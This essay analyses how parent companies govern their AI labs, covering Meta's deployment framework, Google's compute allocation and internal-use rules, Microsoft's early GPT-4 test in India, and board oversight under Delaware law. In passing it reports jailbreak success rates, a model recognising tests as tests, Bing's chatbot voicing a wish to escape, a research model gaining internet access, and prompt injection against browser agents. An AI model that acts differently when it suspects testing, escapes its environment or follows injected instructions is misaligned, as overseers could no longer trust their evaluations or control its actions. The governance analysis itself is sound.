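Meta published its new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* together with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company said the update strengthened how it made decisions about deployment. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk have the most important roles under the framework. They first classify a model's risk without safeguards, which determines the security and other measures it needs. After staff add and test the safeguards, the two officers consider the remaining risk. They can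 then ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the model.

The framework is ambiguous about whether the Chief AI Officer and the Director must both approve a deployment. One passage lets the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director approve it, while a later one requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. On the stricter reading, the Director cannot release a model alone, but the Chief AI Officer may be able to release one that the Director opposes.

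The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs Meta Superintelligence Labs. He supervises the Director and must make sure that the Director has enough staff, money and compute for the work. Meta's chief financial officer repeatedly warned Wang that "this model has to work". If Wang and the Director both had to approve a launch, the Director's approval would add less than it might seem, because the Director works for Wang.

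Most of Meta's safety staff for severe risks appear to work inside the lab. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists as its authors the lab's team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, together with an AI security team. These teams had the kind of access that Google's testers feared losing. They tested Muse Spark at regular intervals during training and examined a version without safety training, which shows what the model can do when it does not refuse.

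They concluded that, without safeguards, the model might substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, and classified it as high risk. Meta added measures to refuse dangerous requests and detect persistent misuse, and the two officers then accepted the remaining risk as "moderate or lower". Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff took part in the review. Meta had already released early versions to a small share of users, with the chemical and biological safeguards on.

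The report includes unflattering results. Automated attackers that adapted over several messages got Muse Spark to break content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing company, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. Staff inside a lab can evidently publish unwelcome findings, at least when the launch goes ahead. How much authority they have would become clear only if they wanted to stop a launch and Wang did not.

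Meta has checks outside the lab. It describes "Lines of Defense" similar to Schuett's three lines. Every new launch must pass a risk review, and an internal governance function periodically examines how the company manages risk. Meta's board oversees compliance. But in its framework, Meta does not give the governance function a veto over a model or promise that the function will report to the board instead of management. Reporting to the board is what makes internal audit independent.

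Meta has also looked outside the company for safety expertise. In June 2026 it appointed Dawn Song, a co-founder of the AI security company Virtue AI, as vice president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). By October Meta and Virtue AI had separated, and a Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). A company that relies on outside specialists can lose them quickly, though the split is not evidence that Meta's own safety team is weaker.

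The weakest part of the new framework may be its route for complaints. Meta promises to let employees report breaches confidentially or anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. But every report will go to the two officers who decide on deployment, as well as to the internal governance function. If an engineer reported that Wang had approved a dangerous model, Wang would therefore be one of the people who received the complaint. Meta could easily fix this by sending any complaint about either officer to an internal auditor who answers to the board.

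## Who decides how shared computing power is divided?

Even with an independent manager and full access to a model, testers may still lack the chips to test it properly. In a group such as Alphabet, the same chips could be used to train the next model, run search or serve paying cloud customers. Someone above the lab has to choose among these uses, and at Google that is ultimately Sundar Pichai, who says that Google DeepMind's needs come first. Researchers at the lab nonetheless say they have to compete for chips, while Google sells large amounts of computing capacity to one of its main rivals.

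### Why safety work needs chips

Finding rare failures takes a lot of computing power. If a model does something dangerous in one out of every 10,000 attempts at a task, testers need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they have compute for only 3,000, the chance falls to 26%. Each attempt may involve an agent working for hours. Once the product is on sale, millions of customers will make far more attempts than the testers did.

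Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity to work out how it reaches its answers, also uses a lot of compute. Researchers run the model on large amounts of text, record that activity and often train additional models to interpret the recordings.

The computing power needed for monitoring grows with the number of customers. A company may use a second model to check the main model's activity for signs of misuse or deception. If the monitor needs 5% as much computing power per request as the main model, the company needs five monitoring chips for every 100 that serve customers, for as long as it sells the product.

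Safety testing needs the most chips just before a launch, when product teams also want chips to serve the new model. Interpretability research rarely has a deadline, so a manager who is short of chips can keep postponing it.

### Google's order of priorities

Google trains and runs its models largely on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips of its own design. In April 2026 Pichai said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he spends "a dedicated hour a week" reviewing how much compute each project and team uses, according to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search latency and Google's $180bn bet*. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car business, also competes with model training for compute.

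On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Pichai how he divides computing power between internal projects and outside customers. He answered that Google starts with what Google DeepMind needs to develop frontier models, because the models are "a foundation for everything we do", and then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud.

He gave more detail on the second-quarter call in July, according to the transcript published by AllMind, a website for investors. Google again started with what it needs "to continue AGI development at the frontier". It then prioritised core products such as Search and YouTube, "as well as Cloud", so it is unclear whether Search outranks Cloud. Within Cloud, customers who use Google's own models and software come ahead of those who want only the chips. Google increasingly serves chip-only customers by installing TPUs in data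 centres it does not run.

In an October interview, Pichai described this policy as "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). His account has some support. In the spring, he had told investors that Cloud would have earned more if Google could have met demand. Even very large paying customers do not always get the capacity they want. Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it didn't have enough capacity, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Constantin's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026).

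Still, Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in a year, to $24.8 billion in the second quarter. By then, its backlog of signed contracts not yet counted as revenue had reached $514 billion. Google expects to count just over half of that as revenue within two years. These contracts could weaken Google DeepMind's first claim on computing power in a severe shortage, because customers can sue if Google fails to deliver the capacity it sold them. The lab's claim is only a policy, which Pichai can change at his next weekly review.

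It is also unclear how much the policy helps safety staff. When Pichai explained it to investors, he talked about training models and serving them to customers. Testing may well count as part of developing a model, in which case it shares the lab's first claim on chips. But the responsibility team has since moved from the lab to global affairs. If the company allocates chips by unit, the team may now have to request them without the lab's priority.

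### What researchers at Google describe

Current and former Google employees told Bloomberg that chips went mostly to people with high-priority projects, such as improving Gemini (*Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, republished in The Star, May 2026). Researchers sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers, and Search and Cloud were also competing for TPUs. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said that three groups inside Google compete for every TPU.

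Google replied that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to the most important priorities, and that it balanced the needs of customers and users against long-term research.

Both accounts can be true, because Pichai gives priority to the lab as a whole and the lab may spend most of its allocation on one very large training run. Andrew Dai, who left Google to found the start-up Elorian, told Bloomberg that Google sets aside compute for individual researchers but that less is available while the company is training a large model. In 2024, one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

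A similar pause could harm safety work more now than it would have then, although none of these researchers was talking about safety teams. Pichai told investors in July that he planned to release models "almost at a monthly cadence". At that rate, a project to improve a test for dangerous abilities could miss three releases during a three-month pause.

The shortage also affects what people choose to study. Dai said researchers who want more compute often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Some safety research would do well under that system, such as a method for making the model refuse dangerous requests without annoying ordinary users. Researchers would find it harder to persuade the people building the next Gemini to support a project that might show it to be unsafe.

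Tom McGrath left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He described chips, promotion and a share in the glory as the "carrot" for working on the big training run, and having no chips as the "stick". He was speaking about top labs in general, so a researcher at a lab without a parent company may face a similar choice.

Google also tried to keep Anna Goldie, a researcher at the lab, by offering her more computing power if she dropped her plan to start a company. This resembles Scharfstein and Stein's model, in which a chief executive placates a manager with a bigger budget instead of higher pay. A sought-after safety researcher could bargain in the same way, but then the chips would go to whoever could most credibly threaten to leave, who might not be the person with the most important test to run.

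Even a famous researcher can lose computing power to another project. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, who had left to start his own company. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI, according to Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*. A much less famous safety lead could hardly count on keeping compute by complaining.

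Before the 2023 merger, Google Brain had used a different system. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Small teams could therefore run experiments that no senior manager had approved, which is useful for anyone investigating a risk that managers do not yet take seriously. The system would be less useful for testing today's models, because one thorough test could cost more credits than a small team has.

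### Selling compute to rival labs

Google's largest known commitments to a competitor are to Anthropic. One agreement includes five gigawatts of TPU capacity (data centres are measured by the electricity they can draw) over five years and access to up to a million chips, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. A separate agreement through the chipmaker Broadcom adds 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. For comparison, Google has been bringing well over one gigawatt of new AI capacity into use in 2026. Meta also has an agreement to use TPUs.

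Chips that Google has promised to Anthropic are not available to Google DeepMind. But Google might have built fewer data centres without customers like Anthropic. Pichai has argued that selling TPUs gives Google economies of scale and helps it invest in the next generation of chips. If so, the sales may leave Google DeepMind with less compute this year but more in a few years. Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead, and Pichai said in October that the current supply reflected choices he made in 2024.

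SpaceX also sells Anthropic, a competitor of its own lab, access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. Clark and colleagues cite Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as an example of bitter rivals whose companies have worked together on computing power. Google also appears to be a customer. On the July call, an analyst mentioned its "third-party compute deal with SpaceX", and Google's finance chief said the company would temporarily use more outside capacity while it built its own.

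The effect of these sales on safety depends on what each lab would have done with the chips. When a chip moves from xAI to Anthropic, xAI has less computing power for both training and testing. Stelling and colleagues' governance scores suggest that Anthropic has the stronger written rules, but it can use the chips to build more dangerous abilities as well as to test for them.

The sales may also change how urgently a parent wants its own lab to win. SpaceX earns money from its data centres when Anthropic does well, so a late Grok model costs the group somewhat less than it otherwise would. But once Anthropic wants the same chips as xAI's testers, a manager can look up what it would have paid for them, even though nobody can confidently estimate the value of the tests.

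### Three ways to divide 100 units

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the rule for dividing compute matters. A group has 100 units of compute, and its teams want 120. Cloud customers want 40 units and pay $5 for each. Search wants 30 and earns $4 from each. The lab wants 40 for a new model that will earn $3 per unit. The safety team needs 10 to test the model, which brings in no revenue.

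If head office ranks the bids by revenue per unit, Cloud and Search get everything they want, the new model gets the last 30 units, and testing gets none. The group earns $410 and launches an untested model. If head office first reserves 10 units for testing, the model gets 20 and the group earns $380.

Under a third rule, the group may not launch the model until testing is complete. Without testing, the model earns nothing and the group makes $320 from Cloud and Search. With 10 units of testing, the group makes $380. Those 10 units are now worth $60 to the group, or $6 each, which is more than any cloud customer pays. A head office that cares only about revenue would allocate computing power to testing before anything else.

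| Rule | Cloud | Search | New model | Testing | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank bids by revenue | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | $410 |
| Reserve 10 units for testing | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | $380 |
| No launch until testing is done | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | $380 |
| No launch until testing is done, and testing needs 20 units | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 | $350 |

The reserved share and the launch rule give the same result as long as 10 units are enough. Suppose the early tests turn up something worrying, and the safety team needs 20 units. With a reserved share, the team runs out of compute halfway through and the launch can go ahead. Under the launch rule, the group finds the other 10 units, because $350 is still better than $320.

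But the launch rule gives the group an incentive to lower the standard for complete testing. If the safety team would accept 2 units of testing instead of 10, the group could move 8 units to the new model and earn another $24. The rule therefore works only if the people who decide when testing is complete do not answer to the people who want the $24. The rule also provides no compute for work that no launch depends on, such as long-term interpretability research or tests of a model that only the group's own staff use. A company could sensibly combine the two rules by making launches conditional on testing and reserving a share of compute for research.

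Google already uses fixed quotas for another scarce resource. Within Search, it gives small teams budgets of 10 to 30 milliseconds for the delay their features may add. A team that saves three milliseconds can use half of that time for something new. Managers check these numbers even though speed earns nothing directly on any single query. Google could give its safety teams a compute budget in the same way.

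Google's stated policy is closest to a reserved share, since the lab gets the computing power it needs before Google ranks the other claims. But the lab then has to divide its share between training and testing. If its managers favour whatever most improves the next Gemini, testing could still be the lab's lowest priority.

### How much compute goes to safety?

Pichai did not say in October how much computing capacity Google assigns to research or to safety. He presumably could find out, since he said on Cheeky Pint that he knows how many units each project and team uses.

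The best-known public promise came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. So a safety team can run short of chips even at a company with no search engine or cloud division competing for them.

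A percentage can also mislead. That promise applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by a certain date, not to whatever it bought later. If a lab's supply grows fivefold, 20% of the original amount is only 4% of the new total.

A single figure for the share of computing power used for safety would be hard to interpret. A company could count spam monitoring, or the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, which also makes the product easier to sell. The total would look large even if the team testing for biological risks had to stop early. It would be more useful to know how many chip-hours that team requested before each launch, how many it received and when. An internal auditor could collect those numbers without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

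### What a parent's money can buy

A small share of a rich parent's compute may be more than a stand-alone lab could afford. In July Alphabet expected capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. One per cent of that is about $2 billion, which a stand-alone lab might find much harder to set aside for work that brings in no revenue.

Early planning may matter even more than money. Pichai said a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. A stand-alone lab that suddenly needed to do three times its planned testing might be unable to rent the chips at any reasonable price, while a parent company already owns a large supply and can move some of it from another use.

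Some founders who left Google would disagree that a parent company gives people more compute. Goldie said that after raising $335 million, her start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, had obtained about as much compute as Google offered her to stay. She no longer has to ask "10 layers above me for permission". Dai valued being able to pay for a year's supply and know that nobody would take it away. But these founders may need much less compute than a company training and testing the largest models, and founders who couldn't find enough chips are less likely to appear in such an article.

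Alphabet's money has limits too. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 121% of the cash from its operations. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the same quarter. It was in no danger of running out of money, since it had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. But as it raises more from outside investors, it has to show them that its chips earn a good return, and Pichai told investors in July that the company uses a "disciplined" framework based on return on investment. Safety tests do well on that measure mainly when a launch depends on them.

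A parent company's strongest advantage is probably its power to move chips at short notice. Google showed in 2024 that it could halt other research for months to free compute for a training run. It could do the same for a few weeks to finish a safety test, if the testers could bring their request to Pichai during his weekly hour.

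## What happens when other parts of the group use the models?

Alphabet's businesses share models as well as chips. Once Google DeepMind has trained a model, engineers across Google can write software with it, product teams can build it into Chrome or Search, and data-centre staff can use it to save computing power. AI developers usually do their most thorough safety review before a public launch, but much of this use starts without a public launch.

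### How a model spreads through the group

The best-documented use is writing software. AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's engineers generate the code with Gemini and review it. With AI agents, they finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Meta set a target for some teams that 65% of engineers would use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they submitted in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

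Large software companies reuse a lot of code, so a flaw that a model introduces into one team's work can end up in products whose managers never chose to use that model. The flaw might be a simple mistake, or the model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model can also come from outside the group. Some Google DeepMind staff may use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report cited by The Decoder, so Google's reviewers also have to catch errors in code written by a competitor's model.

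Models also help run the infrastructure. AlphaEvolve is an agent that uses Gemini to discover algorithms. In its *Progress Report* (2026), Google said it had used AlphaEvolve to make its data centres more efficient, improve the design of its TPUs and speed up AI training, including the training of the Gemini models that power AlphaEvolve. When Google announced the agent in May 2025, one of its scheduling methods had been running in the data centres for more than a year. Outsiders could hardly have asked about its risks during that time, because they didn't know it existed. The risk was probably small, because AlphaEvolve writes code that engineers can read and test before they use it, which they could not do with the actions of a model that controlled a data centre directly.

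Separate subsidiaries use some of the models. In 2024 researchers at Waymo built an experimental driving model called EMMA on top of Gemini. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, worked with Google DeepMind on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Staff at companies like these have equipment and training that most of the public lacks, so a lab that has tested how much a model helps novices still knows little about how much it would help these employees.

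### Why a launch review can miss this

When colleagues use a model, reviewers often lack the date, product and type of customer that a launch would give them to consider, because a trial gradually turns into routine use. Suppose a lab finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in July. In April it gives access to 200 of its own engineers, and in May it adds a few teams from the cloud division. By June, before anyone has held a launch review, 20,000 engineers across the group are each giving the model ten tasks a day. If the model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, that happens about 20 times a day.

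The risks also differ when the user is a colleague. A company knows who its employees are, and it can check their backgrounds, cut off their access or dismiss them. Employees are less likely than strangers to ask for help with a weapon. But they may let the model work with source code, passwords or training systems that no customer could reach, so a misaligned model could do more damage. Testers who consider only malicious customers will miss this risk.

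Internal use can also make a model safer before its public release. Staff can report strange behaviour directly to the model's developers, who can examine the full record and withdraw the model the same day. A group with tens of thousands of engineers gets much more of this testing than a small lab does. The testing helps only if somebody reads the reports and managers treat odd behaviour as useful information rather than a nuisance.

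### Google's two reviews

Google reviews models and applications separately. According to Google, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications built on those models go through the company's launch software, central reviews by risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. Gemini 3 and the browsing agent Google later built with it for Chrome show how the two reviews are related.

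The lab first tested Gemini 3 against its frontier safety framework. Staff worked out how the model might help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and Google acknowledged that its estimates of the harm were "highly uncertain". Britain's AI Security Institute got early access, and outside companies including Apollo Research assessed the model. Google then judged it safe to deploy.

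In Chrome, Gemini can carry out tasks on websites for the user, which creates dangers that a chatbot does not pose. A web page might contain hidden instructions that trick the agent, for example, or the agent might buy the wrong thing. Google added a separate model that can veto actions that don't match what the user wants. It also restricted the agent to data related to the task, checked pages for hidden instructions, and required the user to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

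| Step | What happened | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Staff and outside evaluators looked for dangerous abilities in Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind, with Google's safety and security teams |
| Approving the model | The Launch Review forum decided on its release | Google DeepMind |
| **Responsibility passes** | Chrome's developers connected the model to a browser | From the lab to the product team |
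| Reviewing the application | Reviewers considered the new uses and safeguards | The product team and Google's central risk experts |
| After launch | Staff watched for misuse and new kinds of attack | The product team, and the lab if the model itself was at fault |

The table follows Google's general description of its process. The last column is partly inferred, since Google does not name who signs off each step. The handover is the weak point because the lab approves a model without knowing every product that will use it, and the product team may assume the lab has already dealt with the most severe risks.

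Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers try to give a model the sort of tools and extra computing power that later products are likely to give it. Google also considers whether to repeat its main tests when it releases a new version of a model with materially better abilities. But a new product can use an unchanged model. If access to a browser made Gemini much better at something dangerous, Chrome's developers would have to recognise the problem and report it to the lab.

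The handover also differs between products. Kavukcuoglu runs both the lab and the Gemini app, so he remains responsible when the app adopts a new model. He can settle disagreements between the two teams quickly, but he has a stake in the outcome. Chrome's developers work outside his unit, which makes misunderstandings more likely but gives them less reason to accept his deadline.

Google set up a specialised team, Novel AI Testing, to test advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets the Gemini app or Search's AI Mode use a person's own data with their consent. Such a team can find problems that appear only when several abilities are combined. But when an engineer uses the same model to rewrite an internal database, there is no application launch for a forum to review.

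### What Google requires for use by its own staff

Google's framework, updated in April 2026, has rules for staff use of the models. They are much lighter than the rules for public releases, except for what Google calls "high-risk internal deployments". These are uses that could lead to severe harm, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research.

The requirements depend on whether a model has reached one of the framework's warning levels. In the table below, the two columns on safeguards apply only to models that have reached the relevant level.

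| Who uses the model | Main tests for dangerous abilities | Review of safeguards against misuse | Review of safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Before the first release | Required | Required |
| A few chosen outsiders, at low risk | Google may skip them if its reviewers accept the risk | Required | Required |
| Google staff, for ordinary work | No fixed date | Not required | Not required |
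| Google staff, for high-risk work | No fixed date | Not required | Required |

Google must review high-risk work by its staff once a model has reached a warning level, but it promises only that it will run its main tests before the model's first release outside the company. Staff could therefore use a new model for sensitive work before anyone knew that the work needed a review. Google says it assesses risk throughout development, as appropriate, and may run early tests more often if progress is fast. Both would help, but neither sets a deadline for testing.

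Google exempts its staff from the misuse safeguards because it believes background checks and access restrictions already address the danger from insiders. This reasoning is more convincing for a small lab than for a large group. Suppose one employee in 100,000 would use a model to do serious harm. A lab of 2,000 people then has a 2% chance of employing at least one such person, while a group of 200,000 has an 86% chance. Background checks would lower both figures, but the group would still take on more risk each time it gave another division access to the model.

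Google can detect one of its warning levels only after staff have used a model internally for some time. A model reaches this level when Google has used it to make AI development substantially faster than in the past. At this level, Google recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and the company must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before putting the model to high-risk use.

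In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. The lab's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment by the organisation.

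The 88% figure is only partly reassuring. It implies that about one change in eight needed no human steering or contribution, though a person may still have checked the result. A person who steers an agent may also understand much less of the code than someone who writes it.

The following month Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement may be consistent with the October finding, because if each advance is harder than the last, AI might be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress at its usual speed. Google decides for itself whether progress has accelerated, and its stricter rules depend on the answer. An auditor who could see how the lab calculates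 its index would be a useful check.

### How other developers treat staff use

OpenAI now treats staff use as a separate stage between research and release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, requires a review before staff can use a model and another before its release. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Once staff are using it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

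This rule is simpler than Google's because nobody has to decide whether a use is high-risk. A manager who wants quick access to a model has no reason to describe a sensitive project as ordinary work. But harmless projects have to wait too. OpenAI's stricter approach may have little to do with its independence, since it published the rules after a research model had gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October because of that incident.

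The frameworks that other developers published in 2025 differ in how clearly they cover use inside the company. Meta promised to limit a model it rated high-risk to a core research team, which would have kept it from engineers at Instagram and WhatsApp, but Meta has since replaced that framework. Microsoft said it would pause development as well as deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. That promise ought to cover use by staff, since letting them keep using the model would defeat the purpose of the pause.

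Amazon promised in its 2025 framework not to deploy a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. xAI set a limit on how often a model could lie in an honesty test and still be deployed. Both promises protect the group's own systems only if the company counts use by staff as deployment. California law has since required large developers to address internal use in their frameworks, so the 2025 wording may no longer reflect these companies' rules.

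### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Separate companies can disagree about whether a limited test needs a review. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment" (its later use in a product). It said they had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

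According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Madhyamam Online, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before the model's release, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central.

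Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Its spokesperson Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft then confirmed that they had, but the claim that it ignored OpenAI's advice still depends on the New Yorker's reporting. Microsoft could also have been right that the board reviewed GPT-4, if the review took place after the Indian test.

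During the test, users in India seem to have encountered disturbing behavior from the chatbot months before February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing the new Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. A small trial improves safety only if the people running it pass on what they learn and can delay the larger launch.

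Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, not its parent, so OpenAI could complain, enforce its contract or hold back its next model. If Google Cloud ran a similar test over Google DeepMind's objections, both sides would answer to Sundar Pichai. He could stop the test at once, which OpenAI apparently could not do, or approve it and leave the lab with only the board to appeal to.

### Is a sister company internal?

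A release to a sister company, meaning another subsidiary of the same parent, is not clearly internal or external. Google defines internal deployment as a release restricted to Google employees, and external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google". Waymo and Isomorphic Labs belong to Alphabet but are not part of Google, so on a literal reading of the framework, giving them a new model would be external deployment. Google would have to run its main tests first, unless its reviewers accepted the arrangement as low-risk.

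The framework does not mention Alphabet's other companies, so Google might in practice treat their staff like its own employees and exempt them from the misuse safeguards. But Google's argument for exempting its own employees depends on its background checks and access restrictions, and a sister company's may be weaker. The sister company may also keep its own records, so the lab might not see what people there ask the model to do.

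Legal boundaries can also move without any change in the risk. Under today's definitions, if Google Brain had shared a model with DeepMind just before the two merged in 2023, that would have been an external deployment, because DeepMind was then a separate company. Sharing it with the same people after the merger would have been an internal deployment. SpaceX, a newer group, faces the same question of what counts as internal, and xAI's Grok already runs on its social network X.

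A better definition of internal use would depend on what the lab can control. A lab could count people as internal if it knows who they are, can see how they use the model and can withdraw their access. Waymo engineers who used Gemini through Google's own systems might then qualify. A Google division that ran its own copy of the model and kept the records to itself would not, even though its staff work for Google.

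Google and Waymo could put such conditions in a written agreement. The agreement would bind them less firmly than a contract between unrelated companies, because Alphabet controls both and could set it aside. But it could still name the person at Google whom Waymo must tell before using the model for something new.

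## What can the parent's board see and do?

Alphabet's board oversees Google, Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, so it could decide which of them may use a new model and on what terms. Formally, a parent's board has more power than anyone else in the group. It chooses the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay and can dismiss them. It approves large investments, and it can tell the chief executive to postpone a launch or have an outside expert examine it first. But most directors have other jobs. They typically meet six to eight times a year, and nearly everything they know about the company comes from the managers they supervise.

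### How a warning reaches the directors

Boards leave detailed work to small committees. The audit committee checks the accounts and often the company's handling of major risks, while other committees deal with pay and the choice of new directors. American stock exchanges require the members of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, meaning they don't work for the company or have other close ties to it. Meta is a controlled company, a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. It is therefore exempt from some governance rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent, but its audit committee members must still be independent.

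A finding about a dangerous model passes through several people before it reaches a board committee. The testers report it to the head of the lab, a risk or legal executive decides whether it belongs in the quarterly summary, and the chief executive's staff help set the agenda. If each of four managers passed on 70% of the serious warnings they received, about 24% would reach the directors, and nothing in the directors' papers would show that the rest were missing. If internal auditors report straight to the committee, as Schuett recommends, a warning can skip most of these steps.

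### A lab with 5% of the revenue

If a parent company's board met for 48 hours a year and divided that time among its businesses in proportion to revenue, a lab that brought in 5% of revenue would get 2.4 hours a year. That time would have to cover the lab's research plans, senior appointments and severe risks.

Now suppose the lab has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $3 trillion of harm, three times the value of the whole group. The expected harm is $3 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than the $1 trillion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is only $1 billion a year. Suppose also that the group's other businesses together have expected losses of $1 billion a year, all borne by shareholders.

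| How the board divides its 48 hours | Lab | Other businesses |
|---|---|---|
| By revenue | 2.4 hours | 45.6 hours |
| By expected loss to shareholders | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| By expected harm to everyone | 36 hours | 12 hours |

Directors who cared only about shareholders would have reason to give the lab ten times as many hours as they would based on its revenue, though no board follows a formula like this. Their concern would stop growing once the worst case was bad enough to wipe out shareholders. If the damage in the worst case rose to $6 trillion, the expected loss to shareholders would stay at $1 billion, because they would already have lost everything.

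The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand chance. Directors would have to get that estimate from the lab or an outside expert, because there is no record of past disasters to base it on.

Boards already spend time on AI because it costs so much, but directors can't learn from data-centre budgets whether the latest model helps people make biological weapons.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

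Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have long been Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. (Microsoft is a Washington State company and SpaceX a Texas one, so different law governs their boards.) The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law, but that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

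Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this test in 2006. Shareholders can win by proving that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored the one they had, but proving bad judgement is not enough. For many years judges dismissed nearly all such suits at an early stage.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made these suits a more serious threat. In 2015, a listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell Creameries ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder used his legal right to inspect company records and found that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time for discussing it. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board's minutes did not show that they had told the directors.

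Blue Bell answered that it had followed government rules on food safety and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, calling food safety "mission critical" and holding that the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it. The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so it did not rule on whether the directors were liable.

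### Are a lab's risks as central as listeria?

A lawyer for Alphabet's directors would first argue that Blue Bell was a simpler company. The court described it as "a monoline company that makes a single product", which could not survive if customers thought its ice cream was unsafe. Alphabet sells advertising, cloud computing, phones and taxi rides. If every serious hazard in such a group counted as mission critical, dozens would qualify and the term would mean little.

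Delaware judges have also mostly applied the duty to breaches of law, not to business risk. After Russian hackers used SolarWinds' software to enter its customers' networks in 2020, shareholders sued the company's directors. The judge dismissed the case in 2022, although he accepted that cybersecurity was critical to a software company. SolarWinds had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but neither had reported on it to the full board for about two years. He thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law.

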